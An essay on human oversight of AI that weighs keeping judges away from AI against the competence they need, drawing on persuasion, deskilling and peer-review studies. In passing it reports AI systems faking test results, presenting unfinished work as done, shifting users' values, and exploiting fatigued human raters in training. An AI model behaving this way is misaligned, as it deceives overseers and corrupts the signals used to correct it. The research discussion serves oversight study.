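# Can judges kept away from AI still judge AI-era work?

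## Judges, panels and the competence they need

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people supervise AI systems that may outperform them on the task they are judging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets out two definitions of the problem these methods address. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described a shortage of attention, in which people can review only a little of what a system does and have to train it well from that. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described a shortage of ability, in which the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. A hospital that receives thousands of AI-written scan reports a day is short of attention, even if each of its radiologists could check any single report. A committee that has to accept or reject a mathematical proof none of its members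 can follow is short of ability.

AI laboratories are already short of reviewers' attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

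The proposed methods try to reduce the human's work to something a person can do well. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and the human judge weighs the arguments without doing the task. In recursive reward modelling, developers train models to predict what people would prefer and then use those models to help evaluate more capable ones, a chain that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "ultimately grounded in human judgement". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this and related methods break a hard evaluation into simpler questions that people can answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the work among experts who each know only part of it. An expert who cannot give the right answer can often rule out a wrong one, and the method combines many such partial verdicts to estimate how well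 the system performs. These methods are still largely at the research stage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. That aim doesn't require the supervisor to be human, and in some experiments the weaker system is itself a language model. Keeping a person at the end of the process therefore needs an argument, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers one that combines a logical point with a claim about authority.

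Suppose two runs of a system leave identical internal records, including every input, output and log, but the system strayed from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help, because telling the runs apart requires information from outside it. Similarly, bibliography entries for a real paper and an invented one can look identical, and only a search of the literature separates them.

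A database search can check the bibliography with no person involved, but somebody has to decide what the system is for and what counts as doing it well. Li and colleagues hold that, for systems that serve human purposes, this authority always traces back to people or institutions, however much of the routine checking is automated. This follows from the moral premise that the system ought to serve human purposes, not from the logic alone. Training adds a more practical reason to care about the judge. When developers train a system on judges' verdicts, the verdicts determine what it learns to aim for, so a quirk in the judges' values can pass into the system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives oversight the task of providing a training signal that accurately reflects human values and intentions.

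### Exposure and the unexposed panel

The argument assumes that the judge's standards come from somewhere other than the system, which may not be true of a judge who consults AI every day. An assistant can influence its user without any hostile purpose, for example by producing a persuasive but wrong moral argument on request. Deliberate influence is also possible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so in short conversations. The worry is called value drift, a change in what a judge cares about that the judge would not have endorsed beforehand. If judges' values drift under the influence of AI and developers then train AI on their verdicts, the system helps set the standard by which people judge it.

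One possible safeguard is an unexposed panel, a group of judges whom an institution deliberately keeps from using AI so that they can be compared with judges who use it, much like the control group in a medical trial. Both groups answer the same questions at intervals, and if the AI users' answers change over the years while the panel's don't, AI use is a possible cause. The panel's answers serve as a value baseline, a record of what people care about when AI hasn't influenced them. However, a gap between the groups may only reflect who agreed to join the panel. It may also reflect something the AI users have learned and are glad to have learned, which would not be drift.

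Exposure here means using AI tools or reading AI output, and it varies in amount, kind of task and duration. Someone may read one AI summary a week or keep an assistant open all day, for three months or for five years. A translator who uses AI only for vocabulary has a different exposure from someone who spends the same hours talking over family quarrels with it. Even a careful experiment may have no unexposed group. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of 200 adults, some participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice about it, while the comparison group read a fixed AI-generated response to the same dilemma. This design isolates the effect of conversation well, but everyone in the study read AI text.

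Institutions can also choose how much exposure to AI judges have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists, among measures to protect overseers, regular exercises in which people do their task without AI, and rotations between doing it with and without AI. An institution could therefore limit judges' use of AI without banning it.

### Four parts of competence

Whatever their values, judges also need to be competent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what that takes in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The framework measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

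On their account, monitoring is a problem of detecting signals. The overseer needs access to the right information, and must notice the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation and an available action that would help. Oversight can fail at any of these points. A senior radiologist may have every scan on the screen and never notice the pattern in an AI tool's misses, or may notice it and have no power to suspend the tool.

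Gaube and colleagues also describe what they call a central dilemma: using AI systems may undermine the expertise that people need to oversee them. Yet they observe that oversight increasingly demands technical competence specific to AI, including an understanding of how models behave and err. Both observations matter when deciding whether to keep judges away from AI. A word like "expertise" hides the conflict between them, so it helps to separate domain knowledge, familiarity with AI output, unaided skill and access to assisted checking.

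Domain knowledge is knowledge of a subject, such as medicine, law or mathematics. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a rapid review of the competencies that researchers need, identified eight and found that studies reported domain expertise most often, because readers who don't know the subject miss subtle errors and superficial reasoning. Isolation from AI should leave a judge's existing knowledge intact for a while, but that knowledge should then become outdated at a speed that depends on the field. Where AI writes much of the new work, keeping up with the field means reading AI output. A programmer who studies recent code from a company where AI writes three-quarters of it is exposed to AI even if she never uses an assistant.

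Knowing a subject does not tell a judge how AI work in that subject tends to go wrong. Judges learn that from experience with AI output. Bodkin and colleagues list failures that include incomplete work that a system presents as finished and faked test results. Organisations usually give the overseer's role either to domain experts or to oversight experts trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), so one person need not have both qualifications. A judge isolated from AI cannot develop this familiarity, and a judge who gave up AI would find it quickly became outdated, because the systems change so often. Heavy use does not guarantee it either. A person can know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use.

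Unaided skill is what a person can do in a domain without AI help. Of the four parts, it is the one isolation should protect best, if the judge keeps practising. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, writes none, and may lose the feel for a strategic omission. Isolation stops AI from replacing practice in this way, but the judge still needs contracts to write.

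How much unaided skill an overseer needs is open to argument. In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding of a task that a person needs for meaningful oversight. This is well short of being able to do the whole job by hand. A software developer need not remember syntax but must be able to reason about how a program can fail. A doctor must be able to list possible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognise when to escalate. Lin and colleagues argue for the threshold but do not measure it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test something close to it, which they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, and those people must explain the work without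 AI assistance. The auditors expect deep understanding of the design, good familiarity with the findings, and only the field's ordinary level of insight into why the model behaves as it does. Outside the audit, people may use AI all day, because the proposal treats daily use as compatible with unaided understanding, provided that somebody checks that understanding.

Assisted checking, which means verifying work with the help of AI tools, is the only one of the four that judges isolated from AI lose by definition. It includes searching the literature for every reference in a report, rerunning an analysis on fresh data, and having a second model read what the first one wrote. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who sees no real choice but to have one model read another's output. Assisted checking also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer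 too readily and overlook evidence against it.

### Three judges

Three imaginary people show how the parts come apart. All of them have to judge AI work in intensive-care medicine.

| | Domain knowledge | Familiarity with AI output | Unaided skill | Assisted checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who retired before AI tools arrived | Deep, but ageing | None | Strong once, now out of practice | None |
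| Daily AI user with no medical training | Slight | Good for general failures, poor for medical ones | Slight | Has the tools, cannot tell when they mislead |
| Specialist who uses AI every day | Deep and current | Good | Uncertain | Full |

Being retired is as much a weakness in a judge as having no experience with AI, although retired specialists seem the natural recruits for a panel kept away from AI. A specialist who still treats patients without AI would have current knowledge and practised skill, but would know no more than a retired one about how AI work fails.

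People who use AI daily but have no training in the subject can seem more competent than they are, because the work they hand in may look finished. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) compared eight domain experts with twelve novices, all of whom worked with AI on a data-modelling task. The novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average, and half of the novices produced a pipeline that ran from end to end, against two of the eight experts. But the experts understood the work better. They averaged 51% on understanding, more than twice the novices' score, and four of seven experts could explain the features their model used, against one of ten novices. The groups were small, and the experts' scores varied widely. Training in the subject helped the experts understand the work but did not guarantee it, since three of the eight could not say whether the dataset contained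 the label for attrition.

The entry under unaided skill is "uncertain" for the specialist who uses AI every day, because ordinary work would not reveal a decline. Lin and colleagues argue that the assistant fills the gaps in its user's understanding while it is running, and that the loss shows only when something unusual happens and the person has to reconstruct what went wrong.

Not every panel member needs to be good at everything. Bodkin and colleagues ask only that someone on the responsible team understand each key aspect of a piece of work, and an institution could choose a panel the same way. A practising clinician and a statistician could cover each other's gaps in domain knowledge and unaided skill. But an unexposed panel can't gain familiarity with AI output or assisted checking this way, because anyone who brought either would no longer be unexposed.

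### An example from intensive care

In an invented case, a group of hospitals has more critically ill patients than intensive-care beds every winter. An AI system proposes a new rule that gives each free bed to the patient with the best predicted chance of leaving hospital alive. It supports the rule with a statistical model of survival, which it built from past patients' records, and a long report with tables and references. A group of judges must accept, amend or reject the rule.

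Who should get scarce medical care first is a question about values. A hospital might try to save the most lives or the most years of life, or it might take patients in the order they arrive. It also has to decide whether a patient's age may count. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, hold that legitimate decisions need information about what the general public considers fair, as well as guidance from ethicists. The Covid-19 pandemic made this need clear. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* records the fear that hospitals would refuse people a bed because of judgments about their quality of life or social value. Lay people can take a position on such matters. In a simulated influenza pandemic described in *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic*, a panel of 228 people preferred saving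 the most lives and the most years of life to first come, first served, although a significant number opposed reallocating ventilators.

Judging whether the model is sound means assessing evidence, which takes more than fair-mindedness. The records may cover only patients who received a bed, and so show little about how the others would have fared with one. The predictions may fail for kinds of patients the records hardly include. Some of the studies in the reference list may not exist. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Finding such faults takes medical and statistical knowledge, some sense of how AI analyses go wrong, and probably tools for rerunning the numbers.

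Real allocation schemes have fallen short on both questions. The review *COVID-19*, which compared instruments for allocating ventilators, found that several had poor scientific evidence behind them and had not involved the public. These problems need separate remedies, better data for the first and public consultation for the second. The proposed rule, though, needs a single verdict. That verdict calls for informed judgment, a verdict on a particular case by someone who understands the facts and the options, so it needs sound answers on both priority and the model.

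Judges who avoid AI may keep the values that using it would have changed, but they may also lose the competence to tell whether the survival model is sound. Working with AI every day may give judges that competence, but then nobody can be sure that they would have endorsed their view of who deserves the bed before they started.

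## What using AI does to a judge

The case for keeping judges away from AI rests on the claims that using it shifts people's opinions and erodes their unaided skill. Either claim could be true without the other. An intensive-care specialist might change her mind about who deserves a bed and still be able to find the flaw in a survival model, or she might keep her values and lose that ability. The claims also call for different amounts of isolation. If opinions shift after a few minutes' contact with AI, a panel has to avoid it almost completely, but if skill fades over months and comes back with practice, occasional use would do little harm.

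### Shifts in opinion

A common experiment gives people an AI writing assistant that favours one side of a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set to argue that it is good, and others had one set to argue that it is bad. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as evaluated by 500 independent readers, and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. The survey result matters more for judges, because people may accept a suggested sentence to save time without believing it.

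Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this with two preregistered experiments, planned and recorded in advance, in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while an autocomplete tool offered biased suggestions. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the work when *Science Advances* published it. Participants' attitudes moved toward the AI's position, and most of them did not realise it. Particle.news' summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. A shift of that size, an eighth of the scale's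 range, would rarely turn a firm opponent into a supporter, but it could change the verdict of an evenly divided panel.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that participants' views shifted even when researchers told them about the AI's bias, some before they wrote and others afterwards. An institution therefore can't assume that telling judges to be careful will protect them.

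AI can also influence judges when they are only reading. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results, some with an AI-generated summary and some without. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and support for policies that were closer to its stance. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position made no such difference to intentions or policy support. A judge who never opens a chatbot may still see such summaries when using an ordinary search engine.

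Talking with an AI can also change people's views. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen describes a persuasion study of 77,000 people in which the most advanced models shifted views by 12 to 16 percentage points. Her team also found training methods that made small, open models as persuasive as the most advanced ones, so limiting judges to a small model would not protect them much.

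The evidence is much weaker on how long these shifts last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed participants after the writing task, which cannot show what they thought a month later. When AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) described the earlier experiment, the team was still investigating how long the effects persist. The 2026 experiment on moral values from the previous section did report lasting changes, but its researchers had instructed the chatbot to produce them. Gausen's team followed 3,500 people for a month while they talked to AI systems that encouraged attachment to varying degrees. Over time, people sought the AI's company more but liked it less. The trial concerned companionship, so it is weak evidence about opinions on public questions. But it suggests that studying a single session can miss effects that build up with repeated use, and that how much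 people enjoy a system is a poor guide to its effect on them.

The writing assistants in these experiments were deliberately slanted, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do but don't show how slanted the assistants that judges actually use are. Even a slight slant could matter to a panel, though. Some of twelve judges' individual quirks cancel out when the panel votes, but if all twelve consult the same slanted model, the errors it causes add up.

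### Learning or drift

Gausen defines influence as convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. A good textbook also influences people in this sense. Isolating judges from AI is justified only if using it would cause value drift, a change in values that the judge would not have endorsed beforehand.

Suppose an intensive-care doctor supports the proposed rule for allocating beds, then learns from an AI tool that the survival model predicts badly for patients over 80. She withdraws her support, though her values have not changed. Another doctor believes that age should not count. He spends six months drafting policy with an assistant that always describes benefit in years of life saved, and by the end he thinks that age should count but cannot say what persuaded him. His change of mind looks much more like drift than hers does.

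Some details of the autocomplete experiments support this. Participants who did not notice any influence can hardly have weighed it. Digital Watch also reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. If people were learning from good reasons, reading those reasons in full should work at least as well. The researchers attribute the difference to users effectively writing the biased views themselves, which psychologists have found can change a person's attitudes.

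This evidence is only suggestive, because attitudes mix facts with values. A participant whose view of the death penalty changed may have accepted a claim about deterrence while their values stayed the same. The surveys measured the change in attitude, but not whether it came from a change in factual beliefs or in values.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with Claude and distinguishes distorted beliefs about the world from distorted value judgments. Its criteria for distorted beliefs include an AI that invents statistics or endorses conspiracy theories, and a user who accepts its claims without scepticism and builds on them. The warning signs for value judgments are an AI that gives confident moral verdicts instead of helping people clarify their own values, tells them what to prioritise, or judges someone's character. Users rated such conversations favourably, according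 to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so asking judges whether they are happy with their assistant would not reveal a problem.

Transcripts alone can't show whether an AI changed someone's values. The person may have ignored the AI's confident moral verdict or already agreed with it, so their values would have to be measured before and after. The criteria are still useful for examining how someone formed an opinion. A judge who asks for the best arguments on each side of age-based triage and then writes her own view leaves a different record from one who asks which patient deserves the bed and copies the answer, even if both reach the same conclusion.

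Looking at how values change also helps with a difficulty in defining drift. People can't endorse a conclusion before they find it convincing, so if every unforeseen change of values counted as drift, a judge could never learn anything about morality. A more workable test is whether the judge would have endorsed the way the change happened. Someone who stops supporting quality-of-life scores after hearing from disabled patients would probably accept that listening to them was a proper way to change her mind. Few people would say the same about having their minds changed by a tool that finished their sentences.

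### Skill with the tool switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can analyse the video and mark possible growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

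*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results in full. The 19 doctors, all experienced, performed 1,443 unassisted procedures. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 before the tool arrived (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

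Nobody assigned the doctors at random, and the two periods differed in more than the presence of AI. The mix of patients may have changed, for example, or the season may have mattered. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. In the passage that HMP Global Learning Network quotes, Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unassisted detection. Sánchez calls the finding an early signal and notes that his search found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

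A Norwegian trial provides the main evidence on the other side. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI detection tool. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjusting for which doctor did the procedure, the rates before and after did not differ significantly in either group.

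The Norwegian result doesn't simply cancel the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors' unassisted work during a period when the same doctors were using AI in other procedures, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested it after the tool was withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. Their trial could also have missed a loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors who are still learning tend to improve with time. For the experienced group, the confidence interval makes a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely but leaves room for a smaller one. The two teams also counted different things.

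AI may even help some doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who started with a detection tool later did better colonoscopies. The study used past records of only six endoscopists, so its finding is no firmer than Budzyń's.

If judges lose their unaided skill only temporarily, a panel might not need people who have never used AI. Practising without AI for a while might be enough to restore that skill, though it would not necessarily undo a change in the judges' values.

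People can also perform worse while using a tool without having lost any skill. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers could find more of these cancers without the tool, so they had not lost the skill. They relied on the AI to point out what deserved attention, a form of automation bias. In another trial, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and erroneous suggestions from a language model still made their reasoning less accurate. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

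Isolation protects a judge from this kind of bias while she is deciding a case, but not from bad advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and the doctors' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. An unexposed panel would have much the same problem if a consultant gave it wrong advice.

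### Learning a new skill with AI

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern people who already had the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire a skill while AI does part of the work, in a randomized trial that Anthropic published. They recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. The task imitated a self-guided tutorial, and all participants received brief explanations of the concepts. One group also had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request.

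The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to work out why code fails. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, though this could be due to chance. The developers without AI made more mistakes, including some about the concepts the quiz covered, and the researchers think fixing these mistakes probably taught them to debug.

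Scores within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to debug and check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
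| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The lowest scores came from people who used AI for checking. That looks worrying for overseers, whose job is to check, but the groups were tiny and participants chose how to work. Some may have relied on the assistant because they found Trio difficult. People who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as the group with no AI, and they were faster than the other high scorers. If the pattern holds in larger trials, how people use AI would matter more than whether they use it, and a ban would be a blunt way to preserve skill.

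The trial also provides little evidence about long-term effects, because the quiz came minutes after the task. Anthropic acknowledges that an immediate quiz may not predict how a skill develops. The trial doesn't show that AI erodes existing skills either, because nobody in it had the skill beforehand. It is relevant to future recruits, because a panel may replace its retiring members with people who learned their subject through AI and never acquired the skills that current judges could lose by using it.

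### Oversight and the overseer

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Automation takes over the routine cases that keep operators in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult ones. The more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to take control when the system fails and they are needed most.

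Staff at an AI company describe something similar. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about their use of Claude. The company called the problem a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well means supervising it, which requires the coding skills that people may lose by overusing it. One employee was less concerned about doing the work independently than about losing the ability to use AI safely. To stay sharp, some engineers occasionally did tasks by hand that they knew Claude could do.

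These are impressions, not measurements of skill, and employees may overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. The company recruited respondents through internal channels and direct messages, the answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The Polish doctors' decline is better evidence about skill because it appeared in records of what they found.

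Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. An agent repeatedly interrupts its user to ask for permission, and the user begins to approve requests without reading them closely. The user also stops doing the searching, doubting and comparing that keep judgment in practice. A hospital administrator who approves an agent's hundredth rota change of the day is still formally in control, but may have little idea what the rota now looks like.

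They add that this is also a problem for the AI, because it creates a feedback loop. Developers often train systems on users' approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans, which further weaken the next overseer's scrutiny. The human rater becomes the part of the reward process that a system can exploit. This extends the earlier concern about training on judges' verdicts, because here the system can influence a judge through her attention without changing her values.

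The loop is a prediction, described as potential in a position paper that draws on other people's findings, including self-reports and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. The paper also responds to the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for authorisation, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Evaluating results and authorising actions are different tasks, but the claim that people won't adjust is less secure, since it depends partly on the self-reports, and the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss.

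Even if Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right, isolation would protect only judges who don't oversee AI. A panel that spent its days approving an agent's actions would be exposed to AI output, and by their argument it would become worse at the job for the same reasons as everyone else.

### Reviewers who use AI

Peer review, in which researchers score each other's papers before publication, shows how people judge with AI in practice. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) tested the fear that AI users come to prefer AI work, using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three leading machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a language model had produced, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share exceeded 15%.

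At first glance, AI-assisted reviewers at ICLR, one of the conferences, seemed to favour papers written with AI. On ICLR's scale of 1 to 10, they rated papers with detected AI help 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but papers without it only 0.25 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points.

But the papers in those groups were not equally good. The researchers therefore compared the scores that AI-assisted and unassisted reviewers gave the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. AI-assisted reviewers still gave higher scores, by 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for the rest. The remaining difference between the two figures, about 0.1 points, was small and only weakly supported (p = 0.058).

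AI-assisted reviewers seemed to favour AI-assisted papers because they were more lenient toward weak papers, whether or not AI had helped write them, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as an indicator of its quality. When that review gave a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviewers scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did, and the gap disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of papers rated 8 or more.

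The researchers also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality, which would make its scores almost useless for choosing between papers. Human reviewers who used AI still distinguished good papers from bad, though less sharply than those who did not. AI-assisted reviews matched the conferences' final decisions 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for reviews written without it.

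None of this proves that AI made the reviewers lenient. Comparing scores for the same paper removes differences between papers, but reviewers chose whether to use AI. A reviewer short of time might both use it and be reluctant to write a harsh review, which takes more work to defend. The word-frequency method can also misclassify individual texts, and the scores were final ones, which some reviewers had changed after discussion with the authors and other reviewers. Still, the result shows more precisely what to watch for. In the hospital case, a judge who uses AI might be too easy on a poor survival model, but there is little sign that she would be easier on it because an AI built it.

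### Whether the skills still matter

Some people who are losing skills do not mind. One engineer in Anthropic's survey said of their lost software skills, "I just don't need them anymore!" and expected them to come back if necessary. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will one day return to what it was before AI. In an earlier shift, most programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand when newer languages did it for them. They lost a deep understanding of how memory works, but they could build far more.

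A similar argument can be made in medicine. Sánchez reports a randomized trial of 685 patients in which a detection tool raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital always runs the tool, the doctor's unassisted rate may matter less to its patients than the rate the doctor achieves with it.

A judge, unlike a programmer or an endoscopist, is valuable because she can disagree with the system. If she can only assess its work with its help, her agreement adds little. That is why Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors question people about their research without AI available. But she doesn't necessarily need every skill the system has replaced. One of Anthropic's engineers had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. Losing the ability to debug would be more serious, and debugging is where Shen and Tamkin found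 the widest gap.

The evidence so far cannot settle how much of the ability that matters people lose by using AI. Sánchez points out that trials are usually large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so weak evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. He proposes routinely measuring doctors' performance with and without AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Both methods would test ability directly, whereas surveys of employees rely on self-reports.

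## What a judge loses by staying away from AI

Avoiding AI may protect a judge's unaided skill but weaken other parts of her competence. The argument that it weakens them rests on four premises. The first is that judging AI work takes familiarity with the ways it typically fails, and the second is that people can gain that familiarity only by using AI. The third is that domain knowledge goes out of date as the people in a field adopt AI. The fourth is that some AI work is too long or too difficult for anyone to check without AI tools.

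A doctor who had never seen an AI-written report might miss an invented reference, but she could still notice that a survival model left out patients who never got a bed. If her medical knowledge were five years old, she might also misjudge work by other doctors. And if nobody could check the model by hand, even a panel of excellent doctors with current knowledge could not reach a verdict on it.

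### Familiarity with AI output

European law treats some familiarity with AI as part of an overseer's job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some for hiring and some for triaging emergency patients. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, notice unexpected behavior, interpret output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Providers have to meet these requirements only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

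Article 14 does not require an overseer to have used AI before. A hospital could teach a doctor the limits of a triage tool through documentation and supervised practice. But an overseer must read the system's output to interpret it, so a member of an unexposed panel could not take on this job and stay unexposed. The hospital could still consult the panel about which patients should have priority, since that would not make its members overseers.

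Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, measured one kind of familiarity, the ability to tell whether a person or an AI wrote an article. They took 150 short nonfiction articles from American publications such as the Associated Press and *National Geographic*, and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Freelance annotators read the articles in batches of 60, labelled each one as human or AI, and explained their decisions, without being told which labels were wrong.

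All nine annotators judged the first batch. Four of them did not use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. The other five, who often used language models for writing, caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

The four without this experience did not know how badly they were doing. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experienced group's 4.39. They also had mistaken ideas about AI writing, such as taking any unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced annotators knew which words the models overused. An unexposed panel could make similar mistakes and see no reason to ask for help.

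Only the five experienced annotators judged the other 240 articles, and the researchers tried to make the AI articles among them harder to detect. One batch included articles from Claude, which four of the five had never used, and another included paraphrased ChatGPT articles. The AI articles in the last two batches came from o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and for the final batch the researchers instructed it to avoid the clues the annotators had listed. A majority vote of the five misjudged one article out of all 300. The annotators' individual accuracy varied considerably.

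| | AI articles caught, all batches | Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches | AI articles caught, final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| Annotator 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| Annotator 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Annotator 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Annotator 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

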